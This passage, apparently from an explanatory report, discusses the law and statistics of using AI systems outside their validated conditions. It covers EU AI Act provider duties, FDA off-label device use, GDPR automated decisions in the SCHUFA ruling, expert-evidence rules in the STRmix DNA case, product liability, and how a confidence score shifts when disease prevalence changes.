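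General-purpose systems are even harder to judge because they usually have no original assessment to compare with. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose as one way to become a provider. A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a chatbot clearly fits that description. Schnurr is less sure about staff who rank the applicants themselves but ask a chatbot to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. If this were enough, many employers could become providers through their staff's everyday use of chatbots.

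The Commission's draft guidelines might move some of that burden to vendors. If a vendor presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the chatbot itself as high-risk. An exclusion in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the vendor's marketing contradicted it. An employer who then used the chatbot for hiring would presumably remain a user, since the third route in Article 25 covers only systems that are not classified as high-risk. Even the final guidelines won't be binding.

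In practice, a change of role is very different from a breach, because a provider must manage the system's risks, write its technical documentation, assess and declare its conformity, affix the CE mark and register the system. The new assessment needn't repeat everything, however. Schnurr points to the Commission's general guide to product rules, which lets earlier tests stand for aspects that the modification doesn't affect.

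The original maker stops being the provider of that specific system but has to help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendment, this explicitly includes handing over sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing where relevant. This help would be very useful to a user who wants to extend a system beyond its validated conditions. But the original maker owes none of it under this rule if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that ignores such a restriction could therefore take on all the maker's duties without most of what it needs to fulfil them.

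### When nobody has broken a rule

A lawful change to one system can also take another system outside its validated conditions. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The hospital passes this score to a second system, which advises on anaesthetic doses, and a third, which raises alarms on the ward and uses looser limits for low-risk patients. The vendor of the first system then recalibrates it on more recent patients, which improves its accuracy for elderly people. The vendor had declared such updates in advance, so this one is probably not a substantial modification.

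The other two systems now receive scores on a different scale from the one used in their validation. The ward's alarms may get worse, even though nobody has changed the alarm system and every vendor may have complied with the Act. Schnurr leaves open who is responsible. The hospital is the most likely candidate because it connected the systems, the risk score is input data for the other two, and Article 26 makes users responsible for input data they control. In practice, the hospital can meet this responsibility only if the first vendor tells it about the update beforehand.

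### US medical devices and off-label use

American law gives individual doctors much more freedom. The maker needs FDA authorisation for a particular intended use and may not promote the device for other uses. Most AI devices have reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. This comparison covers intended use, technology and performance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

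Doctors can use a lawfully marketed device for purposes it was not authorised for, which is known as off-label use. Under section 396 of title 21 of the US Code, federal device law does not limit a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer such a device for any condition or disease within a legitimate relationship with the patient. The same section preserves both the ban on promoting unauthorised uses and the FDA's power to restrict a device's sale, distribution or labelling.

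So a doctor who has only a different camera could generally decide to run a patient's photographs through iPredict-DR, even though iHealthScreen could not advertise the software for that camera. This does not settle whether the doctor would be liable for a missed diagnosis. Section 396 protects a practitioner's decision about a patient, so it applies less clearly to a community programme in which technicians screen everyone who walks in, with no doctor involved.

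Altering the device is different from using it off-label. Under US device rules, anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use is a remanufacturer, with regulatory duties of their own. A hospital that retrained the software would have to consider whether it had become a remanufacturer, which is less likely for a hospital that only bought another camera.

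### Decision support that isn't a device

Some clinical software falls outside US device law, so the FDA has never reviewed its performance and there is no authorised use to compare actual use with. Software must meet four criteria to fall outside the law, according to a summary of the FDA's January 2026 guidance by the law firm Covington (2026). It must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. It must display or analyse medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

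Retinal screening software fails the first criterion. A program that suggests drugs from a patient's notes could meet all four. Since January, the FDA has also tolerated software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Before then, it expected a list of options.

In its new guidance, the FDA says that software for time-critical decisions might not leave enough time for independent review, so a program that recommends emergency treatment is likely to remain a device. Covington notes that the FDA hasn't defined "time-critical" and that the guidance doesn't mention AI. Much about how the guidance applies to confidence scores is therefore unsettled. If a program displays only "sepsis, 0.9", it's hard to see what a doctor could review, but the same score might be acceptable if shown with the relevant test results and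 a clinical guideline.

These criteria concern what the maker intends the software to do and don't oblige the doctor to carry out the review. A doctor who accepts every suggestion without reading it undermines the reason for the exemption, but this wouldn't by itself make the software a device.

### Extensions agreed in advance

A maker who wants to widen the conditions of use normally has to return to the FDA. Makers can avoid this with the predetermined change control plans mentioned in the last section. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can later carry out the planned changes without a new submission. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance on them for AI devices in August 2025.

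Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe the three parts of a plan. The maker lists the specific changes, sets out how it will test and introduce each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The testing part includes the standards that an updated version must meet. In one example from the guidance, the maker of a tool that examines skin lesions could use a plan to make the tool work on more smartphones, provided that their cameras meet a minimum specification, but not to add heat imaging or offer the tool directly to patients.

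In the screening example, the maker might add camera B in the same way. It would describe the acceptable cameras in its plan, test camera B by the agreed method, and release the update only if the results met the agreed standard. Extending use from referral clinics to the general public is less likely to qualify, because changes under a plan must stay within the device's intended use and generally within its indications.

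A plan can also cover updates for a single site, which is attractive to a hospital whose patients differ from those in the original study. However, the plan permits only the maker, not the hospital, to make changes. The maker must follow the plan exactly, or the device may become "adulterated" or "misbranded" in violation of federal law. Where there is no plan, as with iPredict-DR, a new camera will probably require a new clearance before the maker can offer it.

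### Guidance that isn't binding yet

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the source of the model card in the last section, appears not to have been finalized. The Congressional Research Service's June 2026 overview mentions the final guidance on change control plans and on cybersecurity, but not this document. Even a final version would consist mostly of recommendations. The FDA uses "should" in its guidance for what it suggests but does not require.

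As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. On 18 August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate such devices, with comments open until 19 October. The paper is neither policy nor draft guidance, so it creates no duties for makers or users.

According to the National Law Review (2026), the FDA wants views on whether scrutiny should depend on both the clinical significance of the output and the system's autonomy. It also raises the idea of a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on the training of doctors, in which a system would first take standard benchmarks and then a clinical test. The agency also asks how to monitor a device built on another company's general-purpose model, which that company could change at any time.

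A doctor can ask an ordinary chatbot a medical question. If the chatbot's maker doesn't intend it for medical purposes, US device law generally doesn't apply, so the doctor isn't departing from any authorised use.

### Aircraft and road vehicles

Pilots have nothing like off-label use. US flight rules require anyone operating a civil aircraft to comply with the operating limitations in its approved manual, and EU aviation law has an equivalent requirement. A US pilot may depart from the rules as far as an emergency requires, but not because a function seems likely to work in slightly worse weather than the manual allows.

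The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing rules for AI within this strict system, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness (Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07). Under EASA's earlier guidance, applicants for approval must define the AI component's operational design domain and monitor whether its inputs stay within it. The proposal is not binding, but EASA is fairly clearly moving toward approvals that depend on the domain, with operating limits that show the crew where it ends.

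Binding rules for road vehicles already require the system to enforce some of these limits. Under the European regulation on self-parking cars, described in the last section, the system must check the conditions against its operational design domain before it starts. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, lets the driver switch the function on only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and that physically separate oncoming traffic. When the conditions end, the car must signal the driver to take over, and if the driver doesn't respond, it must stop.

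These duties fall on the manufacturer, who can't get the vehicle type approved without meeting them. The driver's duties come from national traffic law. The manufacturer's duties work well for limits that a car can sense, such as its speed or the type of road, but less well for conditions that nobody thought to include in the domain, since the car isn't designed to check for them.

Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) includes the automotive and aviation regimes among the product laws that the AI Act uses to classify AI systems as high-risk. Articles 13 to 15 and 26 of the Act don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, but EU lawmakers must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write new rules for those sectors. Mondaq (2026) also reports that, since the 2026 amendment, machinery with AI components has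 to meet only its own sector's safety rules.

### Automated checkers

Most automated checkers are not covered by any of these regimes. Product law generally allows a company to release an update to its online shop because the test suite passed, even if no one has measured how many faults the suite misses. Coverage depends on what the checker is used for. A language model that grades essays could be high-risk under the AI Act if the grades decide who gets into a course, but not if it grades another chatbot's answers in a laboratory. A checker can also count as a safety component of a product. The amended Act is narrower here, according to Mondaq, because features that only assist users or improve performance are not automatically high-risk, provided their failure poses no risk to health or safety.

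The table summarises only product and safety law, as of December 2026. A use listed as allowed or unregulated may still be unlawful for other reasons, such as data protection.

| Regime | Whom it binds | Use outside the stated conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | The maker | Allowed with duties: an unforeseen change of purpose needs a new conformity assessment |
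| | A user who leaves the system unaltered | Barred if it departs from the instructions |
| | A user who substantially modifies the system, or gives a lower-risk one a high-risk purpose | Allowed with the maker's duties |
| US medical devices | The maker | Promotion barred; planned changes allowed under an authorised plan |
| | A practitioner | Generally allowed for the practitioner's own patients |
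| US decision support that meets all four criteria | Nobody, under device law | Unregulated |
| Aircraft operating limits | Operators and pilots | Barred, except as an emergency requires |
| EASA's AI proposal of 2025 | Nobody yet | No binding rule yet |
| EU rules on self-parking cars | The vehicle manufacturer | Barred: the system must check its conditions before it starts |
| Most software checkers | Nobody, under product law | Unregulated |

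## Decisions about people, court evidence and liability

A use that product law allows can still break data protection law. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision. The restriction can therefore apply to a company that only sells scores to customers who then act on them.

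### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans and supplies the estimates to lenders. It puts each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the others did. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

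The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether SCHUFA's scoring fell under Article 22.

The article applies only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect the person. The Court of Justice of the EU read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. To assess the effect on the person, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The Court concluded that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score and a third party "draws strongly" on that score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

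The judges also worried about a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand this information from SCHUFA, and the bank could not supply it because banks generally don't have it.

Such scoring is therefore prohibited unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. In every case, the safeguards must include at least the person's right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision. Further limits apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

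Where a national law authorises the scoring, the safeguards must also include appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and measures to minimise the risk of error. The Court didn't say what makes a procedure appropriate. But if a lender used a score validated on people with permanent jobs to judge people who had just started freelancing, and nobody had checked whether it predicts repayment for new freelancers, it would be hard to call the procedure appropriate. The GDPR also requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to demonstrate their compliance, so a written record of the conditions in which the score was validated would be useful evidence.

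### What the judgment leaves open

The Court did not set a threshold for when a decision draws "strongly" on a score. Refusal in almost all cases is enough, but a bank that refuses two-thirds of low scorers after looking at their payslips may or may not meet the test.

Whether calculating a score counts as an automated decision under Article 22 depends on how customers use it, which makes compliance difficult for the supplier. If a supplier sells the same score to one bank that follows it automatically and another that treats it as one consideration among many, the calculation would be an automated decision in the first case and perhaps not in the second. If the second bank's staff gradually stopped considering anything else, the bank would no longer be using the score in the workflow where it was validated, and it might also put the supplier in breach of Article 22 without telling it. Suppliers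 therefore have good reason to ask customers how often they depart from the scores.

The ruling is about credit agencies and contracts. Its reasoning also seems to apply to a company that scores job applicants for employers who nearly always reject those with low scores. It's less clear how that reasoning applies to a hospital's risk score when a doctor also examines the patient.

The Court also didn't decide which exception SCHUFA could use. The contract exception refers to a contract between the person and "a" data controller, so a credit agency could argue that the borrower's contract with the bank is enough. The Court left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised the scoring. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts, because the relevant provision regulates how scores are used, not how they are created. If the provision doesn't authorise the scoring, SCHUFA was acting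 without a legal basis.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), in February 2025, the Court of Justice held that a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A company that considers some of this information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the person's interest in access against the company's interest in secrecy. Someone who learns which data produced their score may be able to show that it was a poor fit for their circumstances, though the ruling doesn't give them a right to see validation studies.

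### The proposed change to Article 22

Article 22 has not changed since the SCHUFA judgment, but an amendment is pending. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. EDRi, a digital rights network, objected in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

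Several member states' governments in the Council of the EU had the same concern. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions. The compromise would mainly loosen the contract exception. Under the June draft in the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could also have made it. A bank could then automate its loan decisions without having to show that its staff couldn't make them. If several automated methods worked equally well, the bank would have to use the least intrusive one.

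The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position on 21 October. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by late November, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The June draft's explanation of the article doesn't redefine "decision", so the SCHUFA ruling would presumably survive the amendment.

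The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with rules that allow most solely automated decisions, provided there are safeguards, and keep stricter limits for decisions based on sensitive data.

### Reliable methods and the facts of a case

Courts meet confidence scores as evidence too. In US federal courts, Rule 702 governs the testimony of experts, and a party that wants to call one must show the judge that four things are more likely than not:

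- The expert's knowledge will help the jury, or the judge in a trial without one.
- The testimony is based on sufficient facts or data.
- It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

To judge whether a method is reliable, courts usually start with the factors the Supreme Court listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* in 1993. They ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards control its use and how widely experts accept it.

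A method can pass all of these and still fail the last requirement of Rule 702. Suppose a patient sues a clinic, and an expert relies on iPredict-DR, the retinal screening software from earlier sections, to testify that an old photograph shows disease. The study with the DRSPlus camera is good evidence that the method is reliable. But if the photograph came from another camera, the study provides little evidence about whether the method works on it, and the expert needs some other reason to believe it does. Disputes about the last requirement are therefore often about how much the case differs from the validated conditions.

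Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the rules of evidence, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts and litigants had treated Rule 702's requirements as matters for the jury, rather than the judge, to weigh. To correct this mistake, a 2023 amendment wrote the "more likely than not" standard into the rule's text.

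### DNA mixtures outside the tested range

The best-known disputes of this kind are about software that analyses mixed DNA. A swab from a gun may carry DNA from several people who touched it. The laboratory measures which genetic variants are present at a set of locations and how strong each signal is. When one person contributed very little, some of their variants may not show up at all, and others may be hard to tell from noise. Software such as STRmix considers many combinations of genetic profiles that could have produced the signals, and works out how well each one explains them. It then reports a likelihood ratio:

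$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{P(\text{signals}\mid\text{the suspect contributed})}{P(\text{signals}\mid\text{an unknown person contributed instead})}$$

The likelihood ratio is not the probability that the suspect contributed. Multiplying it by the odds from the other evidence gives the odds that the suspect contributed. If the other evidence made the odds one to a million, a ratio of 49 million would raise them to 49 to one, a probability of 98%.

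Likelihood ratios, like confidence scores, can be well or badly calibrated. If the software's model is right, at most one in $x$ people who did not contribute will get a ratio of $x$ or more. If the model handles faint signals badly, such ratios could be more common, and a jury could not tell this from the number.

In September 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group that advised the White House, reviewed the evidence for this software. It considered the programs a major improvement on analysts' subjective judgement. But it found that studies had established their validity only for mixtures of DNA from up to three people in which the person of interest, if the smallest contributor, supplied at least 20% of the intact DNA. PCAST said the programs needed substantially more testing beyond this range, though it didn't say that they failed there.

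*United States v. Gissantaner* concerned a sample outside the range. Police found a pistol in a chest in the house where Daniel Gissantaner lived. He had a felony conviction, so he could not lawfully possess a gun. A swab from the pistol held DNA from three people, one of whom had contributed only about 7% of it. The Michigan State Police laboratory used STRmix, which calculated that the DNA signals were 49 million times more likely if Gissantaner was a contributor than if he was not.

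The number of people was within PCAST's limit, but the 7% contribution was only about a third of the minimum share. The defence argued that general studies of STRmix could not establish its reliability for such a small contribution, and that the laboratory's own validation was inadequate for this kind of sample. The trial judge appointed two independent experts and then excluded the evidence in 2019.

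The government appealed before trial, arguing that scientists had tested STRmix extensively, published the results in dozens of peer-reviewed articles, and found few errors. In one study that the appeal court cited, researchers compared mixtures with the DNA of 300,000 people known not to have contributed, and the software correctly excluded them 99.1% of the time. Most of the wrongful inclusions had low likelihood ratios. Crime laboratories across the country, including the FBI's, used the software.

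In March 2021 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed the exclusion. It found that STRmix satisfied each of the *Daubert* factors and that the laboratory had applied it reliably enough. Gissantaner could still challenge the evidence before the jury.

The 99.1% figure is weaker support for this result than it looks. It is an average over many mixtures, so the error rate for three-person mixtures with a 7% contributor could be much higher. A test on 300,000 people also cannot directly confirm that a ratio of 49 million is as rare among non-contributors as it should be.

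In a more relevant study from 2018, Bright, Richards and colleagues, some of them developers of STRmix, pooled validation data from 31 laboratories on 2,825 mixtures of DNA from three to six people, covering a wide range of mixture proportions and equipment. When a person had contributed little DNA, the likelihood ratios became less informative both for true contributors and for others. This is reassuring because it suggests that faint samples tend to produce weaker evidence rather than strong but misleading evidence. However, outsiders have found such results hard to check. Three months after the appeal decision, a draft review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found too little public data to independently assess the reliability of DNA mixture analysis, including analysis by software.

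The Sixth Circuit decided the case before the 2023 amendment. A judge hearing the same objection today would have to find it more likely than not that the method worked on a sample like this one, and could not leave the question to cross-examination. The result might well be the same, given the 2018 study, but the judge would need to explain why that study covers the sample.

### AI output without an expert

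Rule 702 applies to witnesses who testify as experts, so a party could avoid it by presenting a program's output through a witness who is not an expert. For example, a police employee could upload a photograph to a face recognition program, print the result and describe it in court without knowing how the program works. Furman reports the committee's view that Rule 702 does not clearly apply to such a witness. The hearsay rule is unlikely to help either, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

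The committee's answer was a proposed Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. If a party offered machine-generated output without an expert, and the same content would have counted as expert testimony from a human, the output would have to meet the standards of Rule 702. After the comments, the committee came to favour a revised draft with several changes:

| | Published in 2025 | Revised draft, May 2026 |
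|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated" evidence | Output of "artificial intelligence", with a definition taken from a 2020 statute |
| Standards | Refers to Rule 702 | Sets out the four requirements in full |
| Expert to establish reliability | Not required | Ordinarily required; other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the other side | Not in the rule's text | Required |
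| Exempt | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a court can accept without proof, such as distances from an online map |

The draft's explanatory note addresses validated conditions more directly than the text of Rule 702 does. It lists "function creep", the use of a process for unintended purposes, as one source of unreliability. Under the note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, and whether the process "has been validated in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand". The note doesn't define "sufficiently similar", so both sides in *Gissantaner* could have cited it in support of their positions. If no one can explain a system's reasoning, the note allows for an expert who could describe how developers trained the system and rely on validation studies that show a low error rate.

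The committee received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule as published, 27 wanted revisions and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and some feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI output without an expert. Others wanted separate standards for AI, but that would subject the same output to different tests depending on whether an expert presented it.

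The sharpest disagreement was about whether there is a problem yet. The Department of Justice said that the cases had not appeared and that judges could already require an expert. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished software that only copies the contents of a phone from an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or infers who knows whom. Andrea Roth, a law professor, pointed out that under the current rules a judge could admit the AI tool's output through a lay witness without examining its reliability.

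On 7 May 2026 the committee agreed unanimously to discuss Rule 707 further rather than publish it again. It recommended no action in its report to the body that oversees it, which met on 3 and 4 June. The committee planned to present the revised draft to AI experts and practising lawyers at its autumn meeting. Even if the rule had been published in summer 2026, it could not have taken effect before December 2028, so it is unlikely to apply before December 2029.

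Until then, a lawyer can still ask the judge to require an expert when the other side offers AI output without one. The questions in the draft note are useful for making that request, though no court has to apply them.

### Negligence after a departure from instructions

Someone harmed by the use of an AI system can sue the user for negligence. They generally have to show that the user owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in that position, and caused the harm. Using the system outside its instructions makes it easier to prove that the user fell below that standard, but isn't proof on its own.

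Courts differ in how much weight they give to a doctor's departure from a drug maker's instructions. In *Mulder v. Parke, Davis* (1970), the Supreme Court of Minnesota held that such a departure was prima facie evidence of negligence, which the doctor then has to explain, provided that medical testimony linked it to the injury. Other American courts treat the maker's instructions as one piece of evidence about proper care, and off-label use is not negligent in itself. In England, a doctor is usually not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support the decision and that opinion stands up to logical analysis.

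In all of these places, the reason for departing from the validated conditions matters a great deal. A clinic that compared two cameras on its own patients before switching would be in a much better position than one that switched because the new camera was cheaper. The harm an error could do and the cost of a check also matter. In the community screening example, a health service could have specialists re-examine a sample of the people the software cleared, which would cost little compared with missed eye disease.

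Causation is often harder to prove than carelessness, because the system also makes mistakes within its validated conditions. Suppose the software detects disease in 90% of diseased patients with camera A, but only 70% with camera B, which a clinic uses instead. Of every 100 diseased patients, the clinic misses 30. If camera B misses everyone camera A would have missed, 10 of those 30 would have been missed anyway, and the change of camera accounts for the other 20. Any one of the 30 can therefore say that the change probably made the difference. If camera B's detection rate were 85%, the change would account for only 5 of the 15 missed cases. A patient would then probably lose on the usual standard of proof, unless something in their own photograph suggested that the camera was the cause, or the court was in one of the American states that compensate people for a lost chance of a better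 outcome.

Both calculations need a measured detection rate for camera B. If nobody has measured it, the patient may be unable to prove causation, even though the lack of a measurement is what the clinic did wrong.

In the EU, national law still governs claims against users of AI. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove fault and causation when AI causes harm, but withdrew it in 2025. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a user's failure to follow the instructions may serve as evidence of fault, and some countries may treat that failure as a basis for liability by itself.

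### How potential jurors judge a doctor

A doctor who follows the instructions still has to decide what to do with each recommendation. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each member of a representative sample of 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which an AI system advised a doctor on a treatment. The system recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The doctor's decision always led to harm, and participants judged whether the doctor should be liable.

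When the system recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, participants did not similarly favour doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care. Participants seem to have cared both whether the care was standard and whether the doctor followed the system. The researchers concluded that liability law is unlikely to discourage doctors from using such tools and may even encourage them to do so.

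That would be worrying if people gave the same credit to a doctor who followed a system outside its validated conditions. The experiment didn't test this, because its stories didn't vary whether the system suited the patient. Real jurors would also hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case together. The patient's lawyer would surely tell them that the maker had never tested the system on people like the patient, and this could easily change their view of a doctor who followed its advice.

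### What the maker may have to pay

An injured person can also sue the maker. Product liability depends mainly on whether the product was defective, so the person often doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

In the United States, a maker can defend itself by showing that the user misused the product in a way the maker could not reasonably have foreseen. That defense is much harder to make if the maker's own support staff have been answering questions about the excluded camera. For medical products, many states also let a maker meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctor. A precise statement of the validated conditions therefore protects the maker and puts more of the risk on a doctor who ignores it. The warning "not tested in people under 22" would probably protect the maker more than "Use with care in other populations".

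Directive (EU) 2024/2853 will replace the EU's 1985 product liability directive for products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules. The new directive makes clear that software is a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or the maker's server, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

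A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider both the instructions and reasonably foreseeable use, which the directive's recitals extend to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. If a maker knows that many clinics will connect another camera, and its software gives high confidence scores for images it can't interpret, a warning in the manual may not be enough. A court could reasonably expect the software to reject such images.

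Several other changes affect systems used outside their validated conditions:

- **Updates.** The maker can be liable for defects that arise from its own updates, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety, while the product is still under its control.
- **Disclosure.** If claimants present enough facts to make their case plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, which could include test results for a particular camera or group of patients. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
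- **Difficult proof.** The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the point is likely. The maker can rebut the presumption.
- **Modification.** Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer.

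A maker can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. Passing the maker's own test suite would not establish the defence, because it depends on what was discoverable. A fault that a simple test with camera B would have revealed doesn't qualify.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not financial loss on its own. Someone like OQ, who complained about a refused loan, would have to rely on data protection or other law.

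Sometimes the maker and the user are both at fault. Suppose a clinic connects an excluded camera, the software fails to reject its images as it should, and a patient loses part of their sight. Under the directive, the clinic's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient, and no contract between the maker and the clinic can limit that liability. After paying the patient, the maker can try to recover a share from the clinic under national law. The clinic's record of what it knew about the camera, and when, would be important evidence in that claim.

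## How a confidence score goes wrong when conditions change

A clinic that has recorded which camera it used and whom it tested still has to work out what a score of 0.90 now means, and that depends on what has changed. Simple arithmetic can correct a score for label shift, and covariate shift sometimes does no harm. After a concept shift, the clinic can learn what the score means only from new outcomes.

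### When the disease becomes rarer

Take the retinal screening system that moves from referral clinics to the community. Suppose for now that the service keeps camera A, that diseased eyes look the same in both places, and that only the share of people with the disease changes, from 20% to 2%. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a person with photograph $x$ has the disease are

$$\frac{P(\text{disease}\mid x)}{P(\text{no disease}\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid\text{disease})}{P(x\mid\text{no disease})}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

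where $\pi$ is the share of people with the disease. The first fraction on the right describes how diseased and healthy eyes look, so it stays the same under label shift. Dividing the community's version of the equation by the clinic's version removes it:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, use the same correction to adapt clinical scores to a new setting.

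The disease affects 20% of people in the clinic, or odds of 1 to 4, and 2% in the community, or odds of 1 to 49. Moving from the clinic to the community therefore multiplies everyone's odds by 4/49, about a twelvefold drop. A score of 0.90 meant odds of 9 to 1 in the clinic, but in the community the odds are 36 to 49, a probability of 0.42. The system still displays 0.90 because its calculation doesn't depend on how many other people have the disease.

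| Score shown | Probability in the clinic (20% diseased) | Probability in the community (2% diseased) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Thresholds also have to change. If the clinic referred everyone who was more likely than not to have the disease, its threshold was 0.50. The community service would need a threshold of about 0.92 to follow the same rule.

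Now suppose that the service leaves the threshold alone. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the results for 1,000 people would be:

| | Clinic | Community |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with the disease | 180 | 18 |
| Flagged, without the disease | 40 | 49 |
| Cleared, with the disease | 20 | 2 |
| Cleared, without the disease | 760 | 931 |
| Positive predictive value | 82% | 27% |
| Negative predictive value | 97.4% | 99.8% |

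Moving the system from a referral clinic to the community makes a positive result much less safe to act on, but it raises the negative predictive value, which is the share of negative results that are correct. A service might therefore have a specialist confirm every positive result but accept the negative ones. If the system moved from the community to a referral clinic instead, the negative results would be the concern, because one in 39 people with a negative result would have the disease, up from about one in 470.

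The 99.8% negative predictive value is less impressive than it looks, because 98% of the people in the community are healthy, and declaring everyone healthy would be right 98% of the time. It's also a poor way to detect that the system is missing more sick people. If sensitivity fell to 70%, the system would miss six people in every thousand instead of two, yet the negative predictive value would only drop to 99.4%.

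### What the correction assumes

The correction starts from the old odds, so the score has to be calibrated in the old conditions. If only 80% of clinic patients with a score of 0.90 had the disease, the corrected probability is 0.25, not 0.42. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating before such a correction.

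The service also needs to know how common the disease is in the new place, because this strongly affects the result. A score of 0.90 corresponds to 0.27 if 1% of people have the disease and to 0.60 if 4% do. Public health records may give a rough figure. The service could also work backwards from the share of people the system flags, which should be $0.90\pi + 0.05(1-\pi)$. If the system flags 6.7% of people, $\pi$ is 2%.

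But this calculation relies on the old sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the service switches to camera B, and specificity falls to 93%. The system then flags 8.7% of people, and the formula estimates prevalence at 4.3%, although it is still 2%. The service would correct a score of 0.90 to 0.62 instead of 0.42, even though positive results had become less reliable.

Flores and colleagues' correction is for cases where the condition causes the features, as diabetes causes damage that shows up in a photograph. Other scores use features that help cause the condition, such as a score that predicts heart attacks from smoking and blood pressure. If heart attacks are rarer in a new town because fewer people smoke, the score already accounts for that, and correcting it for the lower rate would count the same difference twice.

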